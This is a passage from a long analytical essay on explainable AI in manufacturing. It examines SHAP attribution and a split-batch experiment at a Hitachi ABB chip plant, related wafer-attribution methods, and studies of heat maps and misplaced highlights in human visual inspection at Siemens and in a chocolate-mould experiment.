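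Chip engineers ask for something closer to a list of machines to prefer than a list of attributions. *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, by Mević and Krivić, describes interviews with four engineers at Infineon, a German chip maker, none of whom expressed a need for attribution scores. Those who run the daily process wanted to know what was currently wrong and where to look. Those who develop new processes also wanted to know how confident the system was and what would happen if they changed a parameter. The interviews lasted about 15 minutes each and were all at one company, so they are only a hint of what engineers elsewhere want.

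The method can only recommend what the plant has already done. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the same wrong temperature. This affects every batch equally, so the temperature explains none of the variation and its SHAP value is zero. To find such a fault, engineers have to vary the temperature on purpose.

### Why the machines might have been innocent

A SHAP value describes the model, which was trained on records from a plant where schedulers did not assign batches to machines at random. Suppose the plant had mostly used QI613 in busy weeks, when batches also waited longer between steps. If the waiting rather than the machine ruined the chips, QI613 would still have received a strongly negative score, and avoiding it would not have helped.

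Attribution can mislead in a less obvious way even when nothing is missing from the data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a blood test for diabetes on a patient who has eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, the glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. About 15% of the patients have diabetes. Take a reading of 150. If the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate, breakfast accounts for 24 of the reading and 41 remain, almost exactly what diabetes would add, so the probability of diabetes is above 99%. If the patient ate 110 units, only 21 remain and the probability falls to about 21%.

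A model with both inputs would therefore give a large breakfast a negative SHAP value for diabetes. The value correctly describes how the breakfast changes the model's estimate, but it doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease. Similarly, if a leak detector gives higher readings in a warm hall, a model that predicts leaks from the reading and the temperature will give warmth a negative value, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that heating the hall prevents leaks.

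Martin and Haufe address this by changing what "known" means in the Shapley formula. When they add a feature, they treat the features already in the set as values fixed from outside rather than observed. Breakfast then gets no importance. But the calculation needs a causal graph like the one for Bosch's assembly line, which covered 98 measurements, whereas Lenzburg had 3,614 parameters.

Among the 240 test batches, those that had gone through both recommended machines had an average yield 22.7 units higher than the others, so the pattern also holds in batches the model had not seen. But the same gap would appear if schedulers had sent already troubled batches to the other machines. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correlations and that only an experiment can show whether a change improves quality.

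### One batch, four routes

Hitachi ABB made a new batch of 24 wafers for the test and split it into four groups of six wafers, with 372 chips per group. The groups differed only in the machines used at processes 25 and 166, a 2×2 factorial design that tests two changes separately and together. Because all the wafers came from one batch and were otherwise treated identically, differences in waiting time or raw silicon could not explain differences between the groups.

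The last column of the table is a rough calculation that is not in the paper. It adds the average contributions of the two machines to the average yield of 82.1, which gives the yield an engineer would have expected from the SHAP values.

| Group | Process 25 | Process 166 | Scaled yield | Expected from SHAP averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neither change | QI613 | QP233 | 38.2 | 55.2 |
| 2, implanter changed | QI615 | QP233 | 50.6 | 71.0 |
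| 3, etcher changed | QI613 | QP212 | 85.7 | 70.3 |
| 4, both changed | QI615 | QP212 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Both changes together raised the yield by 47.8 units. This experiment is strong evidence that the choice of machine affects the yield. The plant had used the SHAP values only to choose which two of its 200 processes to test by splitting a batch.

The evidence is much stronger for the etcher than for the implanter. Changing the etcher raised the yield by 47.5 units with the bad implanter and by 35.4 with the good one. Changing the implanter raised it by 12.4 units with the bad etcher but only by 0.3 with the good one, or about one chip in 372. The expected values in the last column were close for group 4 and well off for the other three, so the SHAP averages underestimated the harm done by QP233 and overestimated the harm done by QI613.

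Afterwards the researchers showed the results to senior managers and production experts, who suggested physical causes. QI613 and QI614 tend to shed particles that ruin chips, and QI615 does so less. At process 166, one type of machine has a loading mechanism that scratches the wafer and damages chips at four positions, and QP212 does not have this problem. Both causes are plausible, but the experts already knew which machines they had to account for when they suggested them. The scratch explanation would be easy to check, because the failed chips should sit at the same four positions on every affected wafer.

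### What the 21.7% compares

Senoner and colleagues lead with a 21.7% cut in yield loss, which compares group 4 with the average of all the earlier batches, not with the other groups. On the scaled figures, that average was 82.1, or 17.9 units below 100, and group 4 was 3.9 units above it. Dividing 3.9 by 17.9 gives 21.8%. The near match with the published figure suggests that the best batch in the data had lost almost no chips.

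The improvement is far larger when measured against the control group. The ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, an article about the study for general readers, reports that the control group's error rate was four times that of group 4. But the control wafers went through the machine with the lowest score at each process, a combination that few batches would ever have had. The comparison with the average is a better guide to what the plant could gain, and the researchers rightly lead with it.

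Group 4's lead is also the weaker evidence, because it comes from six wafers in one batch and, at 3.9 units, is less than a third of the standard deviation between ordinary batches. Half of the plant's ordinary batches had scored above 85.5, so the wafers on the recommended route did about as well as a typical batch. This would make sense if most batches were already using good machines and the benefit comes from rerouting the few that were not. A second and third split batch would have shown how much the gain varies, but Hitachi ABB had good reasons not to make them, since production was near capacity and ruined control wafers are expensive.

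### Why the second-ranked process gave most of the gain

The model ranked process 25 well above process 166, yet changing the etcher helped almost four times as much as changing the implanter. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to how often the plant had used the bad machines. Process importance is an average over all batches, so it depends on both how much harm a machine does and how many batches it handles. The experiment removed the effect of usage, because every wafer in the control group went through the worst machine at both steps.

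The published scores allow a rough check of how often the bad machines were used. A process's SHAP values should average about zero over all the training batches. Since QI615 scored +2.40 and the other two implanters scored between −11 and −13, those two must have handled about 15 to 17% of the batches. The same arithmetic gives at most 11% for the two bad etchers. The bad implanters had indeed been used more often than the bad etchers, and it is sensible for a plant to consider usage when deciding where to start.

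Frequency does not explain the size of the gap, however. According to the SHAP averages, moving a batch from QI613 to QI615 should add 15.8 units and moving it from QP233 to QP212 should add 15.1. In the experiment, the first change added 12.4 units over the control group and the second added 47.5.

Senoner and colleagues also note that the gain from making both changes differs from the sum of the separate gains, and they link this to the fact that a damaged chip cannot be restored. That mechanism would make the combined gain larger than the sum, but in the experiment it was smaller, at 47.8 against 59.9. Suppose particles from the implanter ruin 10 of every 100 chips and scratches from the etcher ruin 40, with 4 chips suffering both. Repairing only the implanter saves 6 chips and repairing only the etcher saves 36. Repairing both saves 46, which is 4 more than the sum, because the chips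 with both kinds of damage survive only if both machines are good.

Ordinary variation between wafers is the simplest explanation. The paper gives one yield for each group and no spread among its six wafers, so it is hard to say how likely a 12.4-unit difference is to arise by chance. Particles may also come and go, in which case QI613 could have been fairly clean on the day of the test, whereas a scratching loader damages every wafer. The experiment convincingly confirmed that the etcher was at fault but left some doubt about the implanter, which the SHAP scores had ranked higher.

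### What the linear model missed

To see whether a simpler method would have worked, Senoner and colleagues fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Only one of the 3,614 parameters kept a nonzero weight. This was x302, from process 25, the only parameter with a correlation above 0.25 with the yield. Every parameter of process 166 got a weight of zero, including the one that ranked third overall by SHAP values, whose correlation with the yield was only 0.09. Adding squared terms and products of parameters to the lasso revealed nothing more.

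An engineer who relied on the lasso would have changed the implanter and left the etcher alone. In the experiment, changing only the implanter gained 12.4 units out of a possible 47.8. A single decision tree did no better on this point, because its branches suggested that QP233 did no harm.

This is good evidence for using models that can learn curved and combined effects, but weaker evidence for using SHAP values in particular. The parameters of process 166 probably let the model identify the machine, which can show up as a narrow band of values that a linear model would miss. But the plant knew which machine had processed each batch, so it could have compared the machines' average yields at each of the 200 processes without any model. If the bad etchers handled about a tenth of the batches and lowered the yield of each by about 14 units, a column recording only whether a batch had used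 one of them would have had a correlation of around −0.3 with the yield, stronger than all but one of the 3,614 parameters. The paper does not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much the SHAP values added to a table of machine averages. They would be more clearly needed where the trouble comes from a setting or from two processes in combination.

### The second product, before and after

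After the experiment, Hitachi ABB adopted the method and applied it to a different transistor chip, whose yield was comparatively low for unknown reasons. The model pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers made a change at each. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than in February to June 2020, and yields varied less. According to the company, its usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not picked out either process. The lasso did not pick them out either, since it set every weight to zero.

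The drop of over 50% came from this rollout, which had no control group, although the ETH Board's article describes it as the result of "one experiment". Every batch after the change took the new route, so the 51.3% would include the effect of anything else that changed in July. The company had also chosen the product because its yield was low, and a product chosen at a bad time tends to recover somewhat by itself. Still, a fall by half that lasts for two months, in a plant that makes thousands of chips a day, is hard to attribute to luck alone, and the earlier experiment makes it more believable that the changes helped. The 51.3% is best read as an upper estimate of what the two changes achieved.

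Senoner also has a commercial interest in such results. Tech.eu's *EthonAI secures €15.3M Series A for AI-Driven manufacturing analytics* (2024) reports that he co-founded EthonAI in 2021 and runs it. The company sells software that analyses production data to find the sources of defects.

Senoner and colleagues expect the method to work best where machines record nearly everything, as in chip, drug and petrochemical plants. They expect it to do worse where people do much of the work by hand, or where the problem comes from a supplier's material, because the data would then not include the cause.

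### Tracing wafer defects to a step, without changing the step

Researchers at IBM have since criticised the use of ordinary SHAP values in chip plants. They object that the Shapley formula averages over every order in which the inputs could become known, although a wafer goes through its processes in only one order. Some of the combinations the formula evaluates are physically impossible, such as a pattern on a wafer that nobody has etched. They also object that unknown values are usually replaced with a plant-wide average, which ignores the wafer's batch.

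Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, propose a version that follows the production order. If $f$ is the predicted probability that the wafer is bad, $x_1,\dots,x_D$ are its measurements in order, and $x^0$ marks a value filled in from similar wafers, the score of measurement $i$ is

$$s_i=f(x_1,\dots,x_i,\,x^0_{i+1},\dots,x^0_D)-f(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,x^0_i,\dots,x^0_D)$$

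The score for measurement $i$ is the change in the prediction when that measurement arrives and everything later is still unknown. An engineer can plot the running total of the scores against time to see when it jumps. The formula needs only two predictions per measurement, while exact Shapley values would require evaluating every subset of 23,498 measurements.

A drawback of using only one order is that a measurement's score depends on when it was taken. In the earlier moulding example, temperature had a SHAP value of 0.40, but here it would get 0.20 if the machine measured it before pressure and 0.60 if it did so afterwards. The later measurement receives the whole joint effect, so when two steps do harm only in combination, an engineer following the scores would go to the later step even if the earlier one is easier to fix.

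Miyaguchi and colleagues tried this on 572 wafers from Albany NanoTech, a research plant in New York State, after a sudden outbreak of one type of defect. About half of the wafers had the defect. Because the plant measures only a sample of wafers at each step, 94% of the values were missing. The classifier caught 80% of the defective wafers when the researchers filled the gaps from similar wafers, and 75% when they did not. From the jumps in one plot, they conclude that the plant could have stopped defective wafers potentially months before the test that found the defect. The plant did not stop any wafers this way, and to do so it would also need to know how many good wafers the same rule would scrap.

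A companion paper by the same team, *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025), replaces measurements with each wafer's processing history, which records the machine, recipe and time of each step. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025) refines the method. For each step, it compares the lowest defect density the wafer could still have reached before the step with the lowest it could reach afterwards. A step cannot lower this minimum, so its score is never negative. On 787 wafers from Albany, the predicted and actual defect densities had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a simpler baseline model.

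In both papers, the jumps for the example wafers coincided with unusually long waits at certain machines, and Idé and Miyaguchi report that one of these waits was the suspected main cause of the defect. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods change the wafer's state at each step in proportion to the logarithm of the elapsed time. A long wait therefore produces a larger change, and usually a larger score, by design. A split batch like the one at Lenzburg, with half of the wafers waiting the usual time and half waiting longer, would test the suspicion directly. Neither paper reports such a test, or any change to the waiting times.

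An engineer who trusts such scores could also overlook a fault, as a study on artificial data shows. In *SHAP Analysis for Diagnosing Anomalies in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Figueroa, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) simulated production lots with two stages and chose which stages were faulty. Machine signals recorded the first stage and wafer images the second. They added up the SHAP values for each kind of data, much as Senoner and colleagues did for each process. When only the signal stage was faulty, the signals received 69% of the total, and when only the image stage was faulty, the images received 74%. When both were faulty, the signals received 78% and the images 22%, which looks like a fault in the signal stage alone. An engineer relying on these totals would have repaired only that stage. Lots with both faults made up 540 of the 900 bad lots in the simulated training data.

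A plant that cannot split batches can try to estimate the effect of a decision from its records. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (Schwarz, Schacht and Klaassen, 2024) does this for white LEDs at ams Osram, where staff decide partway through production whether to rework a lot. Simply comparing reworked lots with the others would be unfair, because staff tend to rework lots that look bad. The paper therefore uses double machine learning. One model predicts yield from the state of the lot, another predicts the decision to rework it, and the method then relates the two models' prediction errors. The estimated gain in yield from a better rework policy is 2 to 3%. This estimate holds only if the records include everything that influenced the staff's decisions. The Lenzburg experiment did not need that assumption, because the plant decided which six wafers went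 to which machine.

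## Heat maps for factory workers at Siemens

Workers who inspect circuit boards have only a few seconds to study an explanation, whereas the engineers at Lenzburg had weeks. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested whether heat maps help such workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The team included all three researchers from the Lenzburg study. Every worker saw an AI quality score for each board, and about half of them also saw a heat map. Workers with the heat map caught 93% of the defective boards, compared with 82% for the others, and made roughly a fifth as many mistakes. However, they did only slightly better than the AI would have done alone.

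### Two hundred boards in 35 minutes

Siemens supplied 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, 50 for each of four products. Each set of 50 showed 43 good boards and 7 with missing, wrong or faulty components. Senoner and colleagues do not describe how Siemens picked the boards, so the defects may have been easier or harder to see than usual.

The interface imitated the factory's inspection software. It showed a photograph of the board, a reference photograph of a good one and the AI's score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly good). The worker then clicked "approve" or "reject" and could not go back. The instructions explained that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. Workers had 35 minutes for 200 boards, or about 10 seconds each.

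The experiment took place in the summer of 2021 with all 56 people available on one shift, including some quality engineers and team leaders. The researchers randomly assigned them to the two versions of the interface. The final analysis covers 9,600 judgements by 48 of them, 22 who saw only the score and 26 who also saw the heat map. They had worked for 13.8 years on average and knew the products well.

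### Where the score and the map came from

The AI used anomaly detection. The researchers gave it another 200 photographs, all of good boards, and it scored each new board by its similarity to them. The measure was the structural similarity index, which compares small windows of two pictures. For a window $x$ of the new picture and the matching window $t$ of a good one, the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,t)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_t+c_1)(2\sigma_{xt}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_t^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_t^2+c_2)}$$

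Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xt}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The index is 1 for identical windows. If a capacitor is missing, the bare board in the new picture has little in common with the capacitor in the good picture, so the covariance is close to zero and the index drops. The researchers rescaled the similarity of the whole picture to a score from 0 to 100.

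The heat map is an anomaly map that shows in yellow and red where the board differs most from the good ones, and in blue where it differs least. The difference may be only dust or a change in lighting. A worker who sees that the red patch is on a speck of dust can dismiss the alarm, instead of having to search the whole board because of a score of 84.

With the limit at 90, the AI was wrong on 5 of the 200 boards, rejecting 3 good ones and passing 2 defective ones. The researchers did not check whether the bright areas of the heat maps lay on the defects, so it isn't known how often the maps were wrong. This can't be inferred from the five wrong scores, because the AI can rightly reject a board while the map highlights the wrong component. The researchers also didn't test whether the highlighted pixels determined the score, an omission Jia and colleagues found to be the norm in industrial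 inspection.

### Fewer missed defects and fewer false rejects

| | AI alone | Workers with the score | Workers with score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defect detection rate | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Defects missed, out of 28 | 2 | about 5 | about 2 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | 3 | about 8 | about 1 |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | | 93.5% | 98.6% |
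| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Average decision time | | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

The numbers of missed defects and rejected good boards are averages per worker, calculated from the published percentages. The decision time is the average of the workers' medians.

Senoner and colleagues found that the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Even a gain of 3.3 points would matter in a factory, but a study of 48 people can't estimate the size of the effect precisely. The difference in decision time was not statistically significant.

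The scores of workers with heat maps also differed less from one another, as the researchers had predicted before the experiment. Part of the reason is probably that people who score close to 100% have little room to differ. The smaller differences matter to a plant that wants the same verdict from every inspector.

### Trust as something people do

In their plan for the experiment, Senoner and colleagues defined trust as the share of correct AI verdicts that a worker does not overrule, whereas researchers often measure it by asking people whether they trust a system. A worker who always followed the AI would score 100% on this measure while accepting every mistake, so the share of wrong verdicts overruled matters too. A worker who always did the opposite of what the AI suggested would score 100% on the second measure but zero on the first, so doing well on both requires telling good advice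 from bad.

The heat map helped workers both accept the AI's correct verdicts and overrule its wrong ones, but about 95% of the reduction in mistakes came from the correct verdicts. The AI was right on 195 boards and wrong on only 5. With the score alone, a worker overruled about 13 of the 195 correct verdicts, and with the heat map about 3, which is 10 fewer mistakes per worker. On the 5 wrong verdicts, each worker made about half a mistake fewer with the heat map.

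The percentages for wrong verdicts also rest on little evidence. They imply that the 22 workers with only the score accepted wrong verdicts in 15 of 110 cases, and the 26 workers with heat maps did so in 4 of 130. All of these cases involve the same five boards. If the defect on one board was obvious once highlighted, that board alone could account for much of the difference.

In the questionnaire afterwards, workers rated whether they could trust the AI system on a scale from 1 to 7. Workers with the score averaged 4.86 and workers with the heat map 5.04, a gap smaller than its standard error of about 0.24. Yet workers with the heat map overruled correct verdicts only about a fifth as often. Siemens would have missed this difference if it had relied on the trust question.

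In a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) also found that visual explanations improved people's decisions without significantly changing how much they reported trusting the system. Reported trust can also rise without decisions improving, so the increase that *Can AI Help Explain AI?* found for written explanations doesn't show that people became better at spotting mistakes.

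One answer did differ a lot between the groups. Asked how well the AI had performed compared with their expectations, workers with the heat map averaged 6.08 out of 7 and workers without it 5.00, although the AI gave both groups the same scores. The heat map seems to have made the same AI look more competent. This is welcome here because the AI was right on 97.5% of the boards, but it would be a problem with a less accurate AI.

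### Why the AI alone did almost as well

Workers who saw only the score did 7 points worse than the AI. They would have matched it by rejecting every board that scored below 90, but they couldn't have known this because nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. Telling them that it was right on 195 of 200 boards might have closed much of the gap without a heat map, but no group in the experiment was told this.

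Workers with the heat map beat the AI by 0.7 points of balanced accuracy on average, and 19 of the 26 beat it individually. This lead is fragile because there were only 28 defective boards, so catching or missing one changes the score by 1.8 points. If the AI had caught one more defect, it would have scored 97.3%, ahead of the average worker with a heat map. The AI was also simple, and a stronger detector installed today might eliminate the workers' lead.

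Workers with heat maps outperformed the AI only by rejecting fewer good boards. The average worker rejected about 1 and the AI rejected 3, while both missed about 2 of the 28 defects. Senoner and colleagues consider a missed defect worse than a false reject, so the workers improved on the AI only in the less serious kind of error.

However, the workers and the AI missed different defects. Workers with heat maps overruled nearly all of the AI's wrong verdicts, so they must have caught nearly all of the 2 defects it missed. They must then have passed about 2 of the 26 defects it flagged. A plant could therefore reject or recheck any board that either the AI or the worker rejects. If everyone behaved as in the experiment, this rule would catch over 99% of the defects and stop at most about 4 of the 172 good boards.

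The heat map may also have helped simply by showing workers where to look. Someone with five seconds to inspect a crowded circuit board benefits from a pointer even without any idea of how the AI works. The heat map did well as an actionable explanation because workers knew what to check, but the experiment can't show whether they benefited from understanding the AI or just from searching in the right place.

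### Who was left out

The researchers excluded 8 of the 56 participants, following rules they had set in advance. In the group that saw only the score, 5 people ran out of time and 1 approved every board. In the heat-map group, 1 ran out of time and 1 performed more than three standard deviations below the group's average. Excluding people after random assignment can distort a comparison, especially when most come from one group. That seems not to have happened here, because an analysis of all 56 participants gives an improvement of 8.1 points.

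The workers who didn't finish do affect the finding on speed, because the decision times come only from those who finished. Five of the slowest workers are missing from the group without heat maps, compared with one from the group with them. Heat maps may therefore have helped slow workers finish on time, but the difference is too small to be sure.

Every worker in the factory had some AI support. Senoner and colleagues considered including a group that inspected boards unaided but left it out to keep the two main groups as large as possible. It is therefore unclear whether the score alone helped the Siemens workers or distracted them.

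The researchers did include such a group when they repeated the task online with 430 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs.

| Online participants | Balanced accuracy | Defect detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.4% | 53.6% |
| Score only | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Score and heat map | 87.6% | 77.7% |

For people who had never inspected circuit boards, the score improved performance by 9 points and the heat map added another 6. Even with both, they did much worse than the AI alone. The repeat supports the main finding with a larger sample, although half of the 861 people recruited dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or were excluded for other reasons. It also shows that a heat map cannot replace experience, since novices saw the same highlights as experienced workers and still missed more than a fifth of the defects.

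### Radiologists with the same kind of help

In a parallel experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. All of them saw an AI score, and about half also saw a heat map, this time from Grad-CAM. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heat maps and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Heat maps made the radiologists more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct verdicts more often (82.1% against 72.4%) and overruled wrong ones slightly less often (50.8% against 57.7%). The result may differ from the factory experiment because factory workers can check a highlight against a reference photograph of the circuit board, while healthy chests vary too much for radiologists to do the same. The AI was also weaker, with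 a balanced accuracy of 82.2% and errors on 5 of the 50 X-rays.

### A large effect among many small ones

The Siemens result is unusual among studies of AI explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments on yes-or-no decisions from 27 articles. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved people's performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations over the advice alone. The gain was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

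On the same scale, the effect calculated from the published statistics is about 1.0 at Siemens, 0.5 in the radiology experiment and 0.4 in the online repeat, all several times the average. Small experiments often exaggerate effects, because a small sample reaches statistical significance only when the measured effect happens to be large. Haag also treats excluding more than 10% of participants as a warning sign. The Siemens study excluded 14%, but its advance plan and the analysis of all 56 people remove most of that concern.

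Another possible reason is that heat maps suit this task unusually well. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, according to which information helps most when its form matches the task. Some of the articles in Haag's analysis involve predicting people's incomes or whether defendants will reoffend, where a list of influential factors gives the reader more to think about. A worker looking for one wrong component needs to know where it is, which a heat map shows.

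*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, found that they can improve performance, but that studies showing no effect or even harm are quite common. Benefits were also rarer in tasks centred on the image than in tasks centred on the AI. Circuit-board inspection is centred on the image, so another plant may not get the Siemens result, particularly if its maps often highlight the wrong place.

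In *Augmented intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article for a general audience, two of the researchers, Senoner and Feuerriegel, call explainability "the missing ingredient that catalyses AI adoption in manufacturing". This goes well beyond the evidence from the Siemens experiment, which did not measure adoption. The workers used the AI because the researchers had put it on their screens, and no plant had to decide whether to buy it, keep it or switch it off. Senoner's company, EthonAI, also stands to gain if plants buy such software.

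### Trust on a running line

Evidence from working factories is much weaker and comes mostly from suppliers and interviews. In *Machine Vision Maturity*, a trade article from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, suppliers of inspection systems say that projects fail, even though the technology works, when a system raises so many false alarms that operators start to override or ignore them. Suppliers see many installations, but they have an interest in how people explain the failures. Aharari instead writes in a conference paper that operators often struggle to interpret what an AI inspection system shows them, which lowers their trust and limits its use.

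The first problem could not have arisen in the Siemens experiment. Because one board in seven was defective, 26 of the AI's 29 alarms were real, and a worker who took every alarm seriously was nearly always right. On a real line defects are far rarer. If one board in a thousand were defective, the rate assumed earlier for the crimps, and the AI's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in twenty would be real. After a week, a worker might stop looking closely at any alarm. A heat map could help workers dismiss false alarms faster, but it could also get them into the habit of dismissing alarms.

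Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common in the experiment than in normal work, but argue that this probably had little influence because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the benefit may be larger or smaller on a line where defects are rare.

Over a longer period, workers may also come to trust the system too much. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) draws on two years of workshops and interviews with technology suppliers and with manufacturers in the car, aerospace and coatings industries. The researchers warn that workers can become so dependent on automation that they gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose problems, and that they can suffer "explanation fatigue" when an interface keeps presenting explanations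 they no longer need. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but a 35-minute session would have been too short to reveal either problem.

Oppermann and colleagues propose an inspection screen with a timeline of the moments when workers corrected the AI. A plant could use this record to track trust through workers' behaviour over months instead of minutes. The plant would also need to know which corrections were right, which would require a later electrical test of the overruled boards. It would need to test a sample of the boards on which the worker and the AI agreed as well, because the record would not show defects that both missed.

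## Misplaced highlights in a simulated chocolate factory

Nobody checked how often the heat maps in the Siemens experiment highlighted the wrong component, so it could not show what happens when they do. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, deliberately included misplaced highlights in two laboratory experiments. Participants looked for faulty bars in photographs of chocolate moulds. They always saw an AI verdict on the mould, and half of the time also a red box around the supposed fault. In the second experiment, boxes in the right place cut errors from 32.7% to 1.9%, but boxes in the wrong place raised them from 29.3% to 54.1%.

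### Five combinations of verdict and box

Each mould held 81 bars in three rows. A faulty mould had one small defect, about 20 pixels across in a picture 1,180 pixels wide. Before each picture, a screen showed for a second and a half whether "machine learning" had classed the chocolate as faulty or okay. The participant then had five seconds to press one key for "faulty" or another for "okay".

Thirty people took part in each experiment. They came from a pool of volunteers at the Dresden University of Technology and were 25 years old on average. Everyone inspected one block of moulds with the verdict alone and another with the verdict and the boxes, and the order varied between people.

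The researchers wrote the AI's verdicts and placed the boxes by hand instead of using a real model and explanation method, which can err in unexpected ways. This let them fix how often each combination of verdict and box occurred. The table gives the combinations in Experiment 2, where each block had 150 moulds, and the share of wrong answers.

| Condition | Mould | Verdict | Box | Moulds per block | Errors, verdict only | Errors, verdict and box |
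|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | Faulty | Faulty | On a sound bar | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Miss | Faulty | Okay | None | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | Sound | Okay | None | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False alarm | Sound | Faulty | On a sound bar | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% |

When an AI correctly rejects a mould but the highlight lies on a sound bar, the post-hoc explanation may be wrong, as Grad-CAM's was on the wafer maps. Or the model may have responded to something irrelevant on the sound bar and been right by luck, in which case the explanation is faithful. A participant who saw a box around sound chocolate could not tell these cases apart.

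In the block without boxes, the first two conditions looked identical because both paired a faulty mould with a correct verdict. The figures 32.7% and 29.3% are therefore two measurements of how often people passed a faulty mould that the AI had correctly flagged. Anyone who followed the verdict would have made no errors on these moulds, but people who could not find the fault in five seconds often overruled the AI.

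### Results of the second experiment

A correctly placed box nearly eliminated these errors and cut the average decision time from 3.2 to 1.2 seconds. A misplaced box left the decision time about the same and raised the error rate by 24.8 percentage points. All of these errors are escapes, because the participant passed a faulty mould.

When the AI missed the fault, people made more errors in the block with boxes (50.9% against 43.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Müller and colleagues point out that, in the block with boxes, a misplaced box (54.1% errors) was no worse than a miss. A correct verdict without a box kept people searching, and a misplaced box removed that advantage. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a later review by Müller, describes misplaced highlights as more harmful than any other AI error in this study. That is true of the increase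 in errors over the block without boxes, but not of the error rate itself.

False alarms did little harm. When a box surrounded sound chocolate, people rejected no more sound moulds and decided a second faster. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the task. Any deviation in a chocolate mould is a fault, so people can tell at a glance whether the box contains one. On an X-ray, by contrast, a false mark may surround a harmless shadow that looks like a tumour.

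Over the whole block, errors fell from 24.3% to 12.5% and decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. A manager who looked only at these averages would have adopted the boxes without noticing the 54.1%.

### Where people stopped looking

Eye tracking showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when a box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds on the same kind of mould without a box. They looked at the actual fault in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 74.9% without a box. This drop of 21.3 points is almost as large as the rise in errors, so most of the additional missed faults were probably ones that people never looked at, rather than ones they saw and dismissed.

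People apparently checked the box, found no defect in it, concluded that the AI was wrong and cut their search short. The time they saved went into inspecting the box, so they did not answer faster. Müller and colleagues had expected faster answers, and without the eye tracker they might have concluded from the unchanged decision times that the boxes had no effect on the search.

The same shortcut gives the right answer on a false alarm, where the chocolate is sound. An empty box looks the same in both cases, and each block had 15 of each, so a participant who passed every mould with an empty box would have been wrong on half of them.

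It is debatable whether this counts as overreliance. Müller and colleagues saw little evidence of it, since no participant seemed to trust the AI blindly and the false alarms did not lead to more false rejects. People even overruled a correct verdict. But they did rely too much on the box, because they treated it as if it showed all of the AI's evidence. The researchers compare this to assuming that a picture does not show a dog because the highlight is on the grass. The instructions did not mention that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation.

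Researchers who study visual cues, a field that long predates explainable AI, call the effect attentional tunnelling. Müller and colleagues cite a mammography study in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient with cancer was free of it. In the chocolate experiment, the effect varied gradually between people. A few hardly searched after seeing an empty box, a few searched extensively, and most were in between.

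### An easier task and smaller effects

Experiment 1 was less tightly controlled than Experiment 2. It had six kinds of fault (air bubbles, fractures, hairs, imprints, nuts and scratches) on an unevenly lit mould, and only nine misplaced highlights per block. People overlooked 4% of the bubbles and nuts but 45% of the fractures. For Experiment 2, the researchers kept only the fractures and copied one bar to all 81 positions to make the lighting uniform.

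| | Experiment 1, without box | Experiment 1, with box | Experiment 2, without box | Experiment 2, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Errors, box misplaced | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Looked at the fault, box misplaced | 85.8% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Time searching the rest of the mould, box misplaced | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |

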